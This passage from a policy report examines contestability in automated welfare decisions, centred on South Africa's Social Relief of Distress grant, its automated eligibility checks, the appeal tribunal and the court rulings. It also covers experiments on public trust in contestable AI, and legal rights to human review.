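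Trust was 0.30 points higher when staff had to answer for mistakes than when developers did. It was 0.12 points higher with citizens as overseers than with political leaders, and 0.18 points higher than with experts. The researchers had expected oversight by experts to produce the most trust, and suggest that Chinese people may see experts as too close to the government. These effects are small. The sample had high trust in the government, and the researchers excluded about 40% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check. The published analysis uses trust in government only as a control variable, so it doesn't show whether people who distrusted the government cared more about who was in charge.

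Still, the result poses a problem for the usual kind of audit, in which specialists check the system on everyone's behalf. Overseers drawn from the public may be more welcome, but they are less predictable. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, was roughly such a body, and it told the city to stop the project.

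## The right to contest: South Africa's relief grant and experiments on appeal and human review

An audit may find that a system works well for most people, but it doesn't correct individual wrongful refusals. People who are wrongly refused need contestability, a practical way to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant can appeal to an independent tribunal, but by 2024 about 98% of appeals were failing.

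The government introduced the grant in May 2020, early in the pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It pays R370 a month (about US$23), less than half of the food poverty line. About 8 million people received it in November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

### How the automated checks refuse people

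The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) uses two automated checks to decide whether an applicant is poor enough for the relief grant. One searches government databases, including those for income tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs that the applicant has another source of money. The other uses data from the applicant's bank to measure how much money came in that month. If the total is above R624, SASSA refuses the grant for that month.

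Both checks make predictable mistakes. The High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes databases that still list people who are no longer active on them. A former student may therefore seem to be still receiving student aid that ended long ago. The bank check treats every deposit as income. Suppose an unemployed woman's brother sends her R800 in March to buy medicine for their mother. The software correctly totals her deposits at more than R624, so SASSA refuses her the grant for March, although she has no income.

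When SASSA added the bank check in August 2020, it declined about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant, according to its own statement, and then agreed to reconsider.

In April 2022 new regulations required everyone to apply online and gave the bank check priority whenever the two checks disagreed. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, blames the digital process for a drastic fall in the number of recipients. The figures in the judgment suggest a more complicated story:

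| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Share approved | 69% | 69% |

The share of applications that SASSA approved didn't change, so approvals fell because fewer people applied, and an appeal can't help people who never applied. Some of these people may have lacked a smartphone or internet access. But the regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have put some people off even if they could have applied in person. The government raised the limit to R624 later that year, after another lawsuit.

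Estimates of how many people SASSA wrongly refuses are high but rough. Researchers calculated in 2021 that outdated unemployment data could lead the agency to reject about 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. In a separate survey of 900 poor people who had missed out on the grant in at least one of three months, an average of 76% each month had been eligible. That figure doesn't measure the error rate of the checks, because the survey covered only people in poverty, and some of them had never managed to apply or had been approved but not paid.

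### An appeal without new evidence

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online. The minister of social development appointed the tribunal, whose members were independent professionals from outside the department and SASSA, according to The Citizen. But the regulations barred appellants from submitting evidence they had not given SASSA when they applied, and the online form accepted only answers to its questions.

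The woman in the example could therefore appeal, but she could not send the tribunal her brother's message about the medicine. The tribunal would see the same R800 that the software had detected. Robodebt unfairly made people prove that they did not owe a debt, but it at least let them send in old payslips.

In September 2024 the department said it was approving around 2% of roughly 10 million appeals, according to the Graaff-Reinet Advertiser (2024). It also said it had approved about 112,000 appeals in the last financial year. That is 1.1% of 10 million, so the two figures probably cover different periods.

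A low success rate does not by itself prove that appeals are failing people, because most appeals should fail if the original decisions are right. The department's director of appeals, John Mokoele, defended the results in this way, crediting better data checks. But a 2% success rate limits how many errors the tribunal can have corrected, even if every successful appellant was eligible:

| If SASSA had wrongly refused this share of appellants | The tribunal corrected at most |
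|---|---|
| 5% | 40% of the errors |
| 10% | 20% of the errors |
| 33% | 6% of the errors |

Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the groups that took the government to court cite a database error rate of 33%. If SASSA had also wrongly refused 33% of appellants, the tribunal would have left at least 94% of SASSA's errors uncorrected. The tribunal could have corrected most of the errors only if SASSA had been right about more than 96% of appellants. That is hard to believe, because both sides in court accepted that SASSA's checks were partly based on unreliable data.

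The tribunal's independence made little difference to this. Independent reviewers may be more willing than SASSA's staff to overrule SASSA, but they still need a fact that justifies doing so.

### The High Court's reasoning

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in 2023. Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025.

He accepted that the government needs safeguards against fraud when it gives grants to millions of people, but said they must be reasonable and fair. He found no good reason to make these people apply online when applicants for other grants can visit an office. He dismissed the suggestion that people in rural areas could borrow a smartphone, for example from their chief.

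Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to correct the state's databases, since updating them is the government's responsibility. On the bank check, he held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. By that definition, the brother's R800 doesn't count. SASSA itself had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its reports.

The government's lawyers had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. They argued that a wider one, with new evidence and a complete rehearing, would correct wrongful exclusions by the checks. Twala agreed that appeals should be wider but still struck down the checks. One reason was the long delay between an application and an appeal. Winning months later does little for someone who needed the R370 for food when they applied. His ruling implies that an agency can't justify a check it knows is unreliable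 by letting people appeal afterwards.

Twala also concluded that the government kept using the bank check partly to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. It denied his claim and said the checks were there to exclude people who did not qualify. If Twala is right, more accurate software would not have solved the problem, because the errors were useful to the agency.

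The judgment does not make automation unlawful in itself, as Gaffley also points out. Twala criticised human discretion too, because the regulations did not tell officials how to resolve conflicts between the two checks. He also allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants how much money they had received in the past month, including gifts, as long as it did not count every gift as income.

To remedy the appeals process, the judge deleted the word "not" from the rule that an appellant "may not submit" new evidence. The order does not require a person to read the evidence or SASSA to explain its refusals.

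### The government's appeal

The High Court allowed the government to appeal, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that Gilbert Marcus, the Treasury's lawyer, defended the checks by saying that no system is perfect and "some compromises have to be made." Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the department, conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected, which is close to the argument Twala had rejected.

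The judges seemed sceptical of the online-only rule. One asked why SASSA offices could not help people too poor to buy a phone. Another asked what had changed since the lockdown, when the government introduced online applications. But the court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and its plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the ruling.

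Van Eeden warned that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people are on the system. He is probably right if humans had to make every decision. Checking 15 million people every month means 180 million decisions a year, which would take almost 9,000 full-time staff at five minutes per decision.

Having people review only the appeals would be much more manageable. If all 10 million appeals arrived in one year, each took 15 minutes, and a reviewer worked 1,700 hours a year, SASSA would need about 1,500 reviewers. At R400,000 each per year, they would cost about R600 million, less than 2% of the R33.6 billion the government budgeted for the grant in 2024–25. Appeals would probably increase once applicants had a real chance of winning, and complicated cases would take longer than 15 minutes, so the cost could be several times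 higher.

A working appeals process would also increase spending on the grant itself. Each additional recipient costs R4,440 a year, so a million more would cost R4.4 billion. The Treasury says the full ruling could cost far more, between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, but most of that would come from raising the grant and the income limit. The government could therefore allow new evidence on appeal without accepting the most expensive parts of the ruling.

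### What happens to trust when decisions are hard to contest

The South African case shows how a right of appeal can fail, but not how that failure affects trust in the agency. No survey seems to have compared trust in SASSA between people who won their appeals and people who lost. The nearest evidence is a British experiment, probably run in late 2024 or early 2025, in which 1,198 people read about hypothetical government systems.

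Each person read three descriptions, one about tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each. In one version, people did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In another, AI did it quickly, consistently and cheaply. The other three described the same benefits, but one added that the AI's decisions were hard to challenge, another that nobody understood how it worked, and the third that the government could no longer manage without it.

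After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they were losing control over its decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, impossible to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |
| AI, government dependent on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |

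Describing the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point compared with the human version, but also made people feel less in control. When the description added that the AI's decisions were hard to contest, trust fell to almost half a point below the human version. The feeling of lost control rose by 1.22 points in total, with 0.36 points coming from the favourable description and 0.86 from the added difficulty of contesting decisions.

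The effect on trust seems weakest for welfare. Compared with the human version, hard-to-contest AI lowered trust by 0.57 points for tax and 0.41 for bail but only 0.20 for welfare, which could be due to chance. But this does not mean that people care less about appeals in welfare. The human welfare office made a worse impression to begin with, since it took weeks to pay people in urgent need. Compared with the version that mentioned only AI's benefits, the difficulty of contesting decisions lowered trust by a similar amount in all three areas:

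| | AI, benefits only | AI, hard to contest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | +0.41 | −0.57 | −0.98 |
| Welfare | +0.67 | −0.20 | −0.87 |
| Bail | +0.38 | −0.41 | −0.79 |

(The first two columns show the change in trust compared with the human version.)

People also became much less keen on AI. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about any of the three problems wanted the government to use less AI, while 45.4% of those who read the human version wanted it to use more. The paper reports the same figure for the share of that group who felt a lack of control, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

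It is less clear that contestability itself caused the drop in trust. The description for tax also mentioned staff cuts, officials who rubber-stamp the AI's decisions and a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", any of which might alarm people. The three problems tested in the experiment all had almost the same effect, so people may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. A pre-test with 301 other people is somewhat reassuring, because those who read that decisions were hard to contest were less likely to think they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state.

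None of the versions described AI with a good appeals process. The experiment therefore shows that people trust the government less when they learn that they can't effectively contest its decisions, but it doesn't show that a working appeal would restore their trust. The lack of an effective appeal could lower trust more than a good appeals process would raise it.

The results can't separate transfer from amplification either, because the human version included no information about whether people could appeal. A human office with a useless appeals process might have lost just as much trust.

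### Whether people want appeals, human involvement or both

Two conjoint experiments included an appeal or a hearing among the features they varied. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain to choose between systems in which AI and officials jointly process applications for visas or parking permits. They first submitted the paper in June 2021, so they probably collected the data more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

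An appeals system made AI more acceptable and the process seem fairer. Greater accuracy and transparency, lower cost, keeping data within the agency and leaving private companies out had the same effects. More human involvement generally increased acceptance, but it had less effect on how fair the process seemed.

The one exception was that when the parking scenario gave officials a lot of discretion, people preferred them to be less involved. Perhaps they worried that officials would use it to favour their friends. If so, they wanted officials to correct the computer's mistakes without making up the rules. Their concern would then resemble Twala's objection to letting officials resolve conflicts between the checks.

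Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make up for a system's other faults, including limited appeals, but found little evidence that it did. An agency therefore can't assume that involving an official in the original decision will lead people to forgive a poor appeals process, and the official may have made the mistake people want to appeal.

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 American adults whether proposals for using algorithms in government programmes were acceptable, fair and efficient. Each person judged five proposals, which varied at random in nine ways. Respondents found algorithms more acceptable when the agency would notify those affected, explain its decisions, offer a hearing and keep a human involved. Accuracy mattered most when they judged efficiency, while the policy area mattered most when they judged fairness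 and acceptability.

An agency that provides these four features treats the affected person as someone with something to say, which is close to what Tyler calls voice. The features also depend on one another. A person may not know there is a decision to challenge unless she is notified, or which fact to correct unless she is given an explanation. The South African woman would need to learn that the R800 was the problem before she could explain it at a hearing. Haim and Yogev had also expected outside oversight and consulting stakeholders to help, but they do not single these out in their conclusions.

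However, in the study of benefit recipients that the Max Planck Society summarised, even a right of appeal hardly reduced their opposition to AI in welfare. Recipients may know more than the general public about how appeals work in practice. They may expect months without money and a letter that repeats the first decision, whereas someone imagining a decision about a parking permit can picture a quick correction. Participants in both conjoint experiments judged a promised procedure without having to use it. An experiment with real appeals could randomly assign refused applicants to the usual process or a better one, then measure how many errors each process corrected and how much applicants, including those who lost, trusted the agency afterwards.

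### Rights to human review in the EU and South Africa

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act both restrict decisions that a computer makes alone.

| | European Union | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Fully automated, based on a profile of the person, with legal consequences or substantial effects |
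| If needed for a contract (or, in the EU, based on consent) | The person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | The person can make representations and get enough information about the system's logic |
| If another law authorises the decision | That law must contain suitable safeguards | That law must specify appropriate measures |

The last row usually matters most for public agencies, because they decide about benefits and taxes under legislation, not contracts. In these cases, neither system's data protection law specifies a right to a human reviewer. Both laws leave the details to the legislation that authorises the automated decision, so someone applying for a bank loan may have a clearer right to human review than someone applying for welfare.

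South Africa's 2022 regulations show how little such legislation can offer. Their appeal process excluded new evidence, which seems a poor safeguard, but Twala did not decide whether it satisfied the data protection act, relying instead on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. Those rights allowed him to strike down the checks themselves, whereas a right to human review would only have let applicants challenge their results one at a time.

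Both laws cover only fully automated decisions, which leaves another gap. An agency might try to avoid them by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. The same logic could apply to a fraud score that officials almost always follow. But a claimant would have to show how heavily officials rely on the score, and she normally sees only the decision in her own case.

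### When the reviewer defers to the system

Human review corrects an error only if several things go right. The affected person has to appeal and be able to supply the missing evidence. The reviewer then has to look at the case afresh and reach the right answer. A simple formula combines these steps:

share of errors corrected = u × e × (1 − d) × a

Here u is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, e is the share of those who can supply the evidence they need, d is how often reviewers simply follow the system, and a is how often they are right when they don't. With invented values:

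| | u | e | d | a | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence allowed | 50% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Evidence allowed, reviewers defer | 50% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 3% |
| Evidence allowed, reviewers look afresh | 50% | 70% | 10% | 90% | 28% |

The first row overstates the effect of the South African rule, since some people won their appeals even without new evidence. But it shows why even conscientious reviewers can't correct a wrong decision when the appeal excludes the relevant facts. The second row shows that Twala's deletion of "not" would achieve little if the tribunal kept trusting the bank check. Even in the third row, most errors remain uncorrected, mainly because half of the people never appeal.

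Reviewers may defer to the computer because they have too many cases, assume it is more accurate, or could get into trouble for approving someone it had flagged. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tries to prevent deference by not telling officials whether its model picked a case. That is harder on appeal, because the reviewer knows that the first decision was a refusal. An agency could instead ask reviewers to record their own conclusion from the evidence before they see the computer's. It could also secretly include some appeals that it knows are justified, to see how often reviewers approve them.

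In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue that SASSA's system can't capture the context of informal livelihoods without human review. A street trader's deposits, for example, may include money she owes her supplier. A reviewer can learn this if there is time to ask the trader, but a reviewer who sees only the trader's bank total has no more context than the software.

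People may be able to distinguish real review from nominal review. In a small study published in April 2026, 43 people used a kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. Either AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with the AI's advice. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly across the three arrangements, which isn't surprising with so few people. In interviews, though, they said they wanted meaningful, not just symbolic, oversight, with a chance to describe their circumstances before the decision and to appeal afterwards.

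### Who uses an appeal

Distrust could make people more or less likely to appeal. A person who distrusts the agency is more likely to think its decision was wrong, but also more likely to think complaining is pointless. Someone who trusts the agency may assume the refusal was correct and not appeal.

Distrust can also discourage people from appealing by lowering the gain they expect. An applicant who believes she has a 2% chance of winning one month's grant can expect to gain R7.40 (0.02 × 370), which may not cover the mobile data and her time. At a 33% chance, the expected gain is R122. Mokoele told The Citizen that most appellants now realise that "even appealing may not yield positive results". He meant this as a sign that the checks were working, but people with good cases will also conclude that an appeal may fail.

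South Africans still filed roughly 10 million appeals despite the low odds. Many applicants probably had no other way to get money, and people whom SASSA refused month after month may have appealed each time. Heavy use of an appeals process therefore doesn't show that people trust it, just as people's use of TraceTogether didn't show that they trusted Singapore's government. When an agency receives few appeals, it may be making good decisions, or its applicants may have given up.

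None of these studies followed refused applicants to see whether those who distrusted the agency were less likely to appeal. Horvath and colleagues found only limited evidence that people's knowledge of AI and willingness to adopt technology changed their preferences, but neither of these is trust in the agency. A useful study would measure applicants' trust in the agency when they apply, then record which refused applicants appeal. It could also tell half of those refused, chosen at random, how often appeals succeed, to test whether pessimism stops people from appealing.

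An agency can also correct some errors without waiting for an appeal. If SASSA staff investigated 1,000 randomly chosen refusals and found that 330 were wrong, the agency would know the error rate among refusals to within about 3 percentage points and could pay those 330 people. If many of the errors had the same cause, such as an outdated student list, it could search for others wrongly refused for that reason and pay them too, including people who distrusted SASSA too much to appeal.
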